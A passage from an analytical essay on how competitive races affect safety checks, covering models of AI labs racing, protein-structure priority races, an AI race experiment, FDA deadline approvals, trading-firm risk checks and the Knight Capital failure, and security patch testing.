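| Three labs race | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the harm its own research could do to the labs | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
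| They choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest for first place closes 91 percent of the gap between 75 and 6 percent if that change comes first, but only 39 percent if the labs already count all the harm. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm will take three times the risk for the same gain in its odds of finishing first. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

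One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve. The two rivals still compete with each other for the prize, and their research can still cause a catastrophe that destroys all three labs' stakes. A promise by all three to slow down would not hold either, since each would gain by breaking it. For the same reason, in the model, labs would not slow down under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that leaves each lab free to set its own speed.

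More competitors mean more danger, as in Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case. Two labs would put 11 percent of their computing power into research and take nearly 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four or five labs would go as fast as the model allows and finish in under 15 months, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. These figures assume that adding a lab does not add danger unless the labs also speed up. If each lab brings its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

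None of these numbers is an estimate of what real companies will do. The 18 months is an assumption, and both it and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose how strongly a head start affects the prize so that racing labs would spend exactly half of their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain an 18-month race, and what would follow if it were that strong, but it cannot confirm that competition produces such a race.

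The conclusions also depend on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. In that case, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average, and the harm that labs impose on one another matters more than the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest fits the assumed pace.

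Such an extreme slowdown looks attractive because safety researchers in the model keep learning at a steady rate even when work on capabilities has almost stopped. If they learned nothing, delay would only lengthen the labs' exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. A rule that could add at most 12 months of delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 47 percent. But Gan counts only the labs' own losses, and including the public's would favour more caution than the common rule in the model provides.

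### When rivals can respond to one another

Gan's labs choose one pace and keep to it, but real companies can respond when a rival slows down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the capability level that this knowledge can handle. Above that level, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves so that capability advances only as fast as safety.

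An example with invented numbers shows when each outcome is possible. Suppose racing instead of pacing makes a company's profits grow 30 percentage points a year faster, but a rival that does the same takes 15 points away, so each gains 15 points if both race. Suppose too that the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

- If that risk is below 15 percent a year, the companies race. Racing is worth more than it costs even when both do it, so an agreement to pace would not last.
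- Between 15 and 30 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each company will pace if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race.
- Above 30 percent, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because slowing down for a while pays even against a rival that never does. Pacing still is one.

In the middle range, both companies would prefer to pace, but neither can make that happen alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to make a company race if it expects its rival to. Faster progress in safety and more patient companies both make pacing easier to sustain.

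Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company keeps a new capability internal for a fixed time before deploying it, and that its rival can see the capability only once it is deployed. During that time, a company can start racing while its rival holds back, and so build up a lead. When the rival finds out, it starts racing too, but it has the same top speed and can never catch up. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead in secret, which makes it more tempting to start racing.

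The delay is decisive only at intermediate levels of risk. If the companies in the example discount future profits at 40 percent a year, pacing can survive a delay of up to about 3 months when the risk of disaster is 16 percent a year, and up to about 18 months when the risk is 20 percent. Below 15 percent, pacing would fail even if companies could see each other's progress instantly, and from 30 percent upwards it can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator with access to it. In their analysis, the delay also postpones the profits and the danger from a new capability, so the result does not directly apply to a company that profits from a secret model immediately.

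An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers companies that cannot restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain level of technology. At that level, each company would rather stop than continue if its rival also stops, and it knows that the rival will see it stop and do the same. If companies learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. If detection is faster but still imperfect, each company is instead tempted to keep going until the other has definitely stopped.

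Trust also matters, because a company may suspect that its rival would never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible, and somewhat faster detection can do harm. It reduces the harm from waiting for confirmation, so companies that would have stopped unconditionally now wait for each other. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough.

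These results are compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases danger, because the teams in that model learn how strong their rivals are but cannot react to what those rivals do. They can use the information only to judge how much they could gain by cutting corners. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models learn what their rivals are doing and can respond, so a company that stops cooperating has to expect retaliation. Publishing a ranking of AI models is closer to the first kind of information, and reporting that a company has paused its training runs is closer to the second.

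### Shared findings and hidden leads

A shorter-lived advantage does not always weaken safety checks. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities, a lead has a half-life of zero and the labs slow to the coordinated pace.

Sharing all discoveries removes both forces. No lab can improve its odds of winning the prize, because everything it discovers moves its rivals forward by the same amount. Each lab also stops ignoring the two thirds of the harm that falls on the others. A lab that speeds up while working separately keeps the benefit of arriving early and spreads the risk over all three labs, but under complete sharing its research brings the whole industry forward, so it gets only its share of both. Complete sharing therefore slows the labs further than removing the contest alone, to 0.06 percent of computing power instead of 0.33 percent.

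Hidden leads are a problem for the simple claim that longer-lasting advantages make restraint easier. A company that can conceal its progress for a year keeps its advantage longer than one whose rivals find out in a week, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the company with more time to hide is more tempted to abandon mutual restraint. Strictly speaking, the delay in that model changes how large a lead a company can build, not how quickly the lead decays. Still, secrecy does help real advantages last.

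In both results, the temptation depends on how much a company can gain before its rivals respond. A short half-life reduces that gain if the lead brings a fixed gain per day, but not if the total prize is fixed, as when customers commit within days. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning cuts research from 50 to 8 percent of computing power, while doubling that effect raises research to the maximum.

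One of Gan's checks supports the simple claim. Labs race harder when the whole takeoff period is shorter and the contest is equally strong. They put 33 percent of their computing power into research when the period at full speed would last 36 months, and 95 percent, the maximum, when it would last 9. Because the same danger is spread over fewer months, each extra month of exposure carries more of it, so delay is worth less. But this check changes the speed of the technology as a whole, not only how long one lab stays ahead of another.

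The main reply to the argument from sharing is that labs share only some of their research, and only after a delay. Gan acknowledges this, and also that labs would be publishing to foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. Each delay restores part of the contest. With the model's numbers, a three-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.25, and an eight-month head start by about 1.8. Eight months is roughly how long GLM-5.3 took to come close to Anthropic's Mythos-class models at exploiting software flaws, although matching one skill is not the same as closing the whole gap.

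Partial sharing might even increase the pressure on safety checks. If rivals can copy a discovery in two months instead of a year, the half-life falls, but a company may still win most of the customers in that time. This is close to the fixed prize in the previous section, where faster decay increased the loss from a 30-day check. In the mixed example there, the loss from waiting kept rising until the half-life had fallen to about 17 days. If an industry moves gradually from secrecy towards openness, the pressure on its checks could therefore rise before it falls, and the industry may never reach the point where leads are too brief to be worth having.

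## What controlled comparisons show about racing and quality

The models so far assume that people cut checks when a rival might get ahead of them. Many accidents follow a rush, which fits this assumption, but it is hard to tell from a case history whether the rush caused the accident. During its COVID-19 vaccine trial, for example, AstraZeneca accidentally gave some volunteers half doses. Hill and Stein think this mistake probably arose from extreme time pressure, but nobody can rerun the trial more slowly to see whether the staff would still have made it.

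Case histories also leave out most cases, because investigators rarely write about rushed projects that turned out well. The projects that attract the most competitors may also be the hardest, and would then go wrong more often even without a race. A fair comparison needs similar projects under different amounts of pressure, and a measure of quality that does not depend on an accident happening. Three bodies of research come closer to this, although none changes the half-life of an advantage while keeping everything else the same.

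### Races to solve protein structures

To work out a protein's three-dimensional shape, structural biologists grow a crystal of the protein, record how it scatters X-rays, and fit a model of its atoms to the data. Extra time on the crystal or the model usually gives a better structure. Most journals require researchers to deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure with the same software. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into an index of quality: the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the model predicts data that the researchers set aside, and the share of implausible bond angles.

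Their sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. They could not observe how much competition a scientist feared, so they estimated each protein's "potential", the number of citations its structure was likely to attract. They based this estimate only on facts known beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

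In ordinary laboratories, the high-potential proteins had about a 10 percent chance of ending in a close race between two teams, compared with 6 percent for the others. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took almost 22 months from X-ray data to deposit. The resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, a gap of about 0.5 standard deviations remained, so careless scientists choosing high-potential proteins do not fully explain the result.

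Hill and Stein tested whether the gap arises because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. They also compared other laboratories with the structural genomics consortia, whose publicly funded scientists aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. The consortia had less to gain from being first, because they published papers on 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. If difficulty explained the whole gap, quality should have fallen as steeply with rising potential in the consortia as in other laboratories.

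As proteins' potential rose, quality fell much less steeply at the consortia than at ordinary laboratories. The two groups did similar work on low-potential proteins, but ordinary laboratories did worse on high-potential ones. Hill and Stein attribute about 0.4 standard deviations of lost quality to competition, along with more than four months of lost working time. They consider the 0.4 estimate conservative because the consortia may also have cared about priority. The estimate assumes that any unmeasured difficulty affected both groups equally.

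The consortia also finished more than a year faster on average, largely because they seldom wrote papers. Their structures were at least as good, so short projects are not necessarily careless. Ordinary laboratories sped up on the kinds of protein that took the consortia slightly longer, which is a sign that the laboratories were rushing.

The finding that structures that ended up in a close race were no worse than the rest fits less well. Hill and Stein reply that scientists react to the rivals they fear, and that a race discovered afterwards is a poor measure of that fear. They therefore used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the extra competition was associated with about two months less work and 0.2 standard deviations lower quality. This method works only if human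 proteins do not differ in quality for some other reason.

Hill and Stein also ran a randomised survey, which avoids the question of difficulty. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with either less than a 10 percent chance or more than a 90 percent chance that another team was working on something very similar. Those who imagined a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Their overall score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing code, was only 3.4 percent lower, though their scores for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones were 5 to 10 percent lower. They may have planned to do each check less thoroughly, or they may not have wanted to admit to dropping any. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers in several sciences gave similar results. About nine in ten of the people contacted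 for each survey did not complete it.

These results support the argument's third and fourth premises, that scientists control their own checks and that they plan less time when they expect a rival not to wait. But a likely rival both makes the project's expected value fall faster and puts more of that value at risk. A scientist who almost certainly has no rival will probably get the credit however long the work takes.

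Drug designers generally need X-ray data that resolve details of 2.5 angstroms (ten-billionths of a metre) or smaller, and about 35 percent of the ordinary laboratories' structures fall short of that. Later teams closed about three quarters of the quality gap, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new crystal, so the scientists had to start almost from the beginning. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure includes every repeated structure, even those that brought no improvement.

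The field once had a custom that reduced this pressure. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other scientists usually left that team to solve the structure, so it could build its model without hurrying. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained.

### How much credit the loser keeps

The first premise holds only if being first is worth something. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured its value in 1,611 races from the same archive. In each race, both teams had deposited their structures before the winner's became public, so the losers had little chance to change their work in response. The comparison therefore shows mainly how editors and readers reward the order of publication. Winners came somewhat more often from leading universities, but adjusting for such differences barely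 changed the results.

The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations over five years and was about 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. It still received 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations, whereas in many models of races the loser gets nothing. When losing carries a smaller penalty, a researcher should work longer before publishing. In the earlier example, where the loser got nothing, the researcher should publish once another day would add less than 1 percent to the work's value. If the loser instead gets 21 percent less than the winner, that threshold falls to about 0.2 percent.

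The loss of citations grows with the delay. Papers released within a month of each other received about the same number of citations, but a paper released eight months after the first received about half as many. Some teams chose to delay, so these figures are an imperfect measure of how fast the advantage of publishing first decays. They still suggest that a structural biologist who spent a few extra weeks on checks would lose few citations, even if a rival published during that time.

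Scientists believe that the danger is much greater. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists and compared their answers with the archive:

| | What scientists expected | What the archive shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that the beaten project still appears as a paper | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by the beaten paper | 59% | 21% |

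The expected loss, which is the chance of losing multiplied by the citations lost, is 16 percent by the scientists' estimates and 0.6 percent in the archive. Pressure on a check can therefore be about 25 times as strong as the facts justify. However, only 9 percent of the scientists contacted replied, and worried scientists may have been more likely to reply. Losing also does some harm to later work. Over the next five years, the later work of scientists on losing teams received 20 percent fewer citations than that of the winners, and 34 percent fewer among novices.

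Journal editors partly determine how much a team gains by finishing first. Nearly three quarters of the difference in citations came from the journals in which the papers appeared, and top journals rarely accepted a paper submitted after its authors had lost the race. Some journals, including *PLOS Biology*, now say explicitly that they will consider such papers, which makes finishing second more valuable.

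Some teams learned they had lost while they were still working on their structures. They took 1.4 years longer than teams beaten after depositing. They also tended to add more structures, wrote more about what the protein does, and more often used a similar known structure, possibly the winner's, to help build their own. This fits the prediction that rushing gains little once a lead is gone. However, the comparison exaggerates the difference because the archive publishes deposited structures within a year, which limited how long the teams beaten after depositing could delay. It also omits teams that gave up before depositing, since they left no record.

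### An experimental race

People may behave differently while they can still catch up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026), 338 people recruited online played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the other player did.

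The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

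Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 percent. Players' general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The finding in the title comes from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions. The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. If a player had just chosen safe development and the race was level, an unsafe choice by the rival raised the player's odds of choosing unsafe development in the next round by about 80 percent. A result this strong would occur about 2 times in 1,000 if there were no real effect.

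The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent. That result is barely significant at the 5 percent level, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. For players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, a larger lead was associated with slightly more unsafe choices. The estimates therefore don't fully support the paper's title.

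The rules also gave trailing players a reason other than fear to make unsafe choices. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player certain to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points per round without risk, unlike a real company in second place, which can still have an accident.

Even if falling behind makes people less careful, this would not contradict the prediction that haste gains little once a lead is gone. That prediction concerns people like the beaten biologists, who could no longer be first. A trailing player could still win the full prize, as a weak team could in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

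The experiment partly supports the fourth premise, because players' choices depended on what their rivals had just done. But every player had a rival, so it cannot show that competition itself increased unsafe choices. It also cannot measure erosion, because a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. The prize and the chance that the race would end were the same in every group. Varying that chance between groups would come closer to testing the half-life, since a race likely to end soon leaves less time to catch up.

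### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Drug reviews show how time pressure might affect a safety check when the reviewer has no rival. The US Food and Drug Administration has had target dates for its decisions since the early 1990s, when drug companies began paying fees to fund its reviews. In 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before these dates were more likely to have safety problems later.

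The FDA said it could not reproduce Carpenter's numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. He then acknowledged mistakes the agency had found, but said that its records also contained errors and that his conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports his revised finding that 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems. That is only about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the comparison considerably.

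Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. This leaves few other drugs to compare them with, and those few may be unusual. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early but may need all the available time for a doubtful one, so drugs approved near the deadline could cause more problems later even if nobody hurried.

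In a more detailed analysis, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions clustered before deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, objected that this analysis omitted obvious confounding variables and that the data contained several clear errors. Both sides in the 2008 dispute described approvals as clustering near the deadline, so deadlines probably affect when reviewers decide. It is still unclear whether they also make the decisions worse.

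If Carpenter is right, the drug studies support the second and third premises by showing that reviewers who can end a check may end it too soon when delay hurts them, even though no competitor is gaining on them. But unlike a half-life, a target date should put pressure mainly on work that would run past it, as with the company that knew its rival would launch in 40 days.

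## Automated trading: advantages that last microseconds

Trading firms lose races every minute, while a structural biologist may lose one in several years. Exchanges time these races to the microsecond, so researchers can measure what being first is worth. The US regulator has also described how and why some brokers let clients bypass a safety check that slowed their orders.

### How a latency race works

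Suppose a trading firm in London is offering to sell a share for £10.00 when the price of a related futures contract jumps in Chicago. The share is now worth £10.05, and every fast trading firm can see this. The £10.00 offer has become a stale quote, an out-of-date price that anyone can still accept. The London firm sends a cancellation while its rivals send orders to buy at £10.00. The exchange handles these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation arrives first, nobody gains. If a rival's order arrives first, that rival makes 5 pence a share at the London firm's expense, and the other rivals get nothing.

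A firm that is only as fast as its competitors has little protection when its quote goes stale. Budish (2023) explains in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* that if five equally fast firms react, the one with the stale quote has only a one in five chance of cancelling it in time. All five saw the same public news at the same moment, so one of them profits only because the exchange has to put their messages in some order.

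Ordinary market data include completed trades and standing offers but not failed attempts, so they can't be used to identify the losers of a race. Aquilina and colleagues could identify them because Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used its legal powers to obtain the London Stock Exchange's full message records. These contained about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days, including notices of failed attempts. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers in the same share, at the same price and almost the same time, with at least one success and one failure.

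Races made up 22 percent of trading volume in the shares of the 100 largest companies, and six firms won 82 percent of all races. In about a fifth of races, the winner would have had a loss at the price one second later. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the first loser's, because the exchange's computers add small random delays.

The estimate of $5 billion a year in race profits worldwide is less certain than these counts. Aquilina and colleagues estimated race profits at about £60 million a year in the UK, then extrapolated to other countries using the relationship between profits and trading volume. The global figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending partly on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

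The most common winning margin is 5 to 10 microseconds, so a pre-trade risk check that takes 10 microseconds can easily turn a win into a loss if it runs before the order reaches the exchange. Checks in a firm's own computers or its broker's run before that point, so skipping them can win races. The London exchange's computers also check orders for risk, but they do so after the orders have crossed what Aquilina and colleagues treat as the finish line, so no firm can get ahead by skipping that check.

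### Why faster trading does not shrink the prize

The best evidence for a fixed prize is Budish, Cramton and Shim's *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the study of two S&P 500 securities described earlier. Trading opportunities in those securities became much shorter-lived but no less profitable.

Budish explains this with a simple model. A firm that posts offers earns half the bid-ask spread (the gap between the prices at which it will buy and sell) whenever an ordinary investor trades with it. It loses money whenever a rival takes one of its stale quotes. Competition sets the spread so that

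investor trades × s/2 = price jumps × average prize per jump

where s is the spread. The prize is the size of the jump minus s/2, or zero if the jump is smaller than that.

Suppose 100 investors a day each trade one share, and the price jumps by 11 pence ten times a day. Investors' total payments equal the total prizes from the jumps when half the spread is 1 penny. Investors then pay 100 pence a day, and each of the ten jumps offers a prize of 10 pence. With five equally fast firms, the firm posting offers earns 100 pence from investors and loses 80 pence to its rivals, while each of the four rivals wins 20 pence. All five firms earn 20 pence a day before paying for equipment, so none would gain by switching roles.

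If all five firms become ten times faster, the opportunities disappear sooner, but the price still jumps ten times a day and each jump is still worth 10 pence to the first firm to trade on it. Together the firms will still spend up to 100 pence a day on speed, and investors pay for it through the spread. In 2010 Spread Networks invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, but the cable quickly became obsolete.

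The direct measurement over time covers only one pair of securities, whose races were worth about $75 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues studied far more securities, but over only nine weeks, too few to show whether the prize changed as trading got faster. In their data, race profits rise with trading volume, and slightly with volatility, so the prize can still grow in a turbulent year. They estimated $7 billion for 2020 by extrapolating from the 2015 relationship, without observing any races in 2020.

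Slower trading signals lose value gradually enough to leave time for checks. McLean and Pontiff reported in 2016 that the returns from stock-market patterns described in academic papers shrink over the months and years after publication. If a signal's returns fall by half in two years, a week's delay for testing loses less than 1 percent of the remaining returns.

Trading firms also have to test the software that competes in latency races, but they can do this before a race begins. A firm that tests for an extra week loses that week's races, which costs it about the same whether the winning margin is a millisecond or a microsecond, unless the software will soon be out of date. Pre-trade risk checks, however, delay each order during the race. Shorter-lived advantages should therefore put much more pressure on these checks than on software testing.

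### Naked access

In the United States, only brokers can be members of a stock exchange, so a hedge fund trades under a broker's identifier. Its orders usually pass through the broker's computers, which can stop an order that exceeds the fund's credit limit or looks like a mistake. In the 2000s, some brokers let clients send orders directly to the exchange without any pre-trade check by the broker, a practice that became known as naked access.

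Naked access let traders skip their broker's check, which saved microseconds on each trade. The consultancy Aite Group found that it grew from 9 percent of US share trading in 2005 to 38 percent in 2009, according to a Reuters story quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *"Naked Access" now 38% of U.S. Trading* (2009). elEconomista reported that access with checks, which was slower and more expensive, had grown only slightly over four years.

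In January 2010 Luis Aguilar, a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), also warned that firms might "sacrifice sound compliance and risk management practices" to trade faster. The SEC proposed banning naked access that month.

The client got the extra speed, but the broker remained legally responsible for every trade under its identifier. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) suggests that brokers might have accepted this risk because they were competing for clients' orders and exchanges gave discounts to brokers with higher trading volumes. A broker that insisted on a slower check could lose business to one that did not.

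Direct access also helped clients keep their strategies confidential and pay lower commissions, and Aite's figures do not separate these motives from the desire for speed. Some brokers that allowed naked orders relied on their clients' assurances that they had suitable checks of their own, so the share of trading with no check at all was probably below 38 percent.

Whether this was erosion depends on how much checking would have been best for everyone. That is easier to judge here than for drugs or AI models, because a latency race mainly decides which trading firm gets the money. If a rule delayed every firm by the same 10 microseconds, mostly the same firms would make the same profits, and ordinary investors would hardly notice. Since society loses almost nothing by waiting, even a check that rarely catches a fault may be worth keeping.

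The possible losses were large. The SEC described a hypothetical malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place orders worth $720 million. In an actual case in 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. News reports put the firm's loss at $225 million or more. The SEC thought an automatic price check would have stopped the order.

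There is less evidence that naked access made such accidents more common. Mizuho's error was a typing mistake at a large brokerage and did not involve a client avoiding its broker's checks. Nasdaq granted about 4,000 requests to cancel erroneous trades in 2008 and about 1,600 in 2009. These figures do not show errors rising as naked access spread, though the fall may reflect calmer markets after the financial crisis.

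In November 2010 the SEC (2010) adopted a rule that effectively ended naked access by requiring brokers to run pre-trade checks under their own control.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

That rule already applied to Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The New York Stock Exchange was launching a programme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had updated its order router to take part. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

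The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault back several years. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that a customer's order was complete, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 Knight reused the flag that had activated Power Peg for the new programme, intending to delete the old code.

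Knight began installing the new software on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On the morning of the launch, the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

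When orders for the new programme reached the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders after customers had their shares. Engineers tried to fix this by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which caused the same fault there. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million.

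A pre-trade limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the orders even after the faulty installation. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limit and lagged during heavy trading.

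### Did haste cause the accident?

Haste is a natural explanation, because the exchange's programme received regulatory approval only about a month before its launch. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports that the New York Stock Exchange had made 35 changes to its trading rules that year and Nasdaq had made 93, forcing firms to keep updating their software. James Angel, a finance professor, noted that exchanges usually try a new platform with a few shares first, but this one launched with all shares at once. Knight also had a commercial reason to be ready, since the exchange designed the programme partly to win back trading volume from Knight and its rivals.

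But the same article gives reasons for doubt. Exchange officials said they had published the details the previous October, and that Knight had successfully tested the system earlier in 2012. They had also told firms to use it for only a few shares at first. Knight's rivals faced the same launch date and do not appear to have had similar problems.

Much of the fault also predated the August 2012 deadline, which cannot explain why engineers failed to retest Power Peg in 2005. Knight started installing the software five days before the launch, which was probably enough time for someone to compare eight servers. The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to review changes to this router, although other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing software. This means Knight did not skip a required review to meet the deadline. Years of frequent updates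 might have discouraged Knight from requiring such a review, but the SEC did not find this.

John Allspaw, a software engineer, objects to using the SEC's findings to explain the accident. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, he argues that the regulator's job was to identify broken rules, and that listing what people failed to do does not explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. The SEC did not establish why the technician believed the installation was complete, or whether staff had seen similar e-mails on ordinary days. Allspaw also asks whether people would judge Knight's precautions as harshly if the firm had lost only $1,000.

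Allspaw's objection is persuasive about the missed server and the unread e-mails. It also weakens the case that haste caused the accident, since nobody investigated how much Knight's rivals had rushed for the same launch. But it is less persuasive about the missing limit. A commenter on his article points out that the SEC had required such limits before the accident, so Knight didn't need hindsight to see the need for them. The SEC had also given an example of a runaway algorithm in 2010 that was very similar to what happened. Allspaw replied that the rule leaves firms to decide which limits are "appropriate". That could excuse a limit that turned out to be too high, but Knight had no automatic limit for the firm as a whole.

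Knight bore a large loss itself, so it already had a strong selfish reason to install that limit. It most likely left it out because it failed to recognise the danger, not because it judged the check too slow. In 2011, another Knight system had used test data for real trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly review its safeguards against mistaken orders.

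The calculation could be different for firms that compete mainly on speed. A firm that won a tenth of the $5 billion at stake in latency races would collect about $500 million a year, more than Knight lost. If a check would make it lose all of those races, the firm might prefer to risk an occasional accident as large as Knight's, if it could survive one.

### Controls at trading firms in 2025

The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by Britain's FCA covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. The firms also introduced new algorithms slowly, using small pilot trades to see whether the algorithms behaved as expected. Many were just as careful when taking an established algorithm into a new market.

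Testing before release was less consistent. Some firms ran unsophisticated simulations or did not seem to consider a wide range of market conditions. Others had no formal written policy for their tests. At some firms, compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the people who built them.

The checks that use up time during a race were in better condition than the tests that firms can finish beforehand, which is the reverse of what competition on speed alone would predict. Regulation is a likely reason, because British firms must have effective pre-trade controls and cannot legally drop them to gain speed. The weaknesses in testing seem to come more from a lack of expertise or organisation than from haste, since a hurried firm would have little reason to release its algorithms so slowly. However, the FCA reviewed only ten firms and relied partly on the firms'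 own assessments.

The review did not examine AI-driven trading separately. Limited simulations could be a bigger problem there, because a model that learns its strategy from data may react to unfamiliar market conditions in ways its developers did not anticipate. The FCA asked firms to keep their testing up to date with their algorithms and new technology. It disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, that it had used attestations (formal assurances from a firm) to make sure two of the firms made progress.

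## Cyber defence: testing an update while attackers move

An organisation that tests a security update before installing it stays vulnerable until the test ends, whereas the delay from a pre-trade risk check can lose a trading firm a race but doesn't make an accident more likely. Suppose the vendor of a hospital's records system releases a patch, an update that repairs a flaw. An untested patch may crash the system and leave doctors without their patients' records. But if the hospital spends a week testing, attackers may use the flaw to steal or lock those records.

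The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. They never agree to wait, so the fourth premise always holds here. But a faulty update and a late one can both harm patients, so a shorter test may protect them better and is not in itself erosion of the safety check.

### When to stop testing

Suppose, with invented figures, that an untested patch has a 2 percent chance of crashing the hospital's systems, at a cost of $5 million. The expected loss from a crash is $100,000, and each day of testing halves it. Each day without the patch also carries a 0.05 percent chance of a successful attack, which would cost $10 million, so waiting costs an average of $5,000 a day.

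The first day of testing saves $50,000, the second $25,000, the third $12,500 and the fourth $6,250. A fifth day would save only $3,125, so the hospital should install the patch after about four days. If it can stop at any moment, the earlier formula for the best length of a test applies, with a steady daily loss W in place of a shrinking lead:

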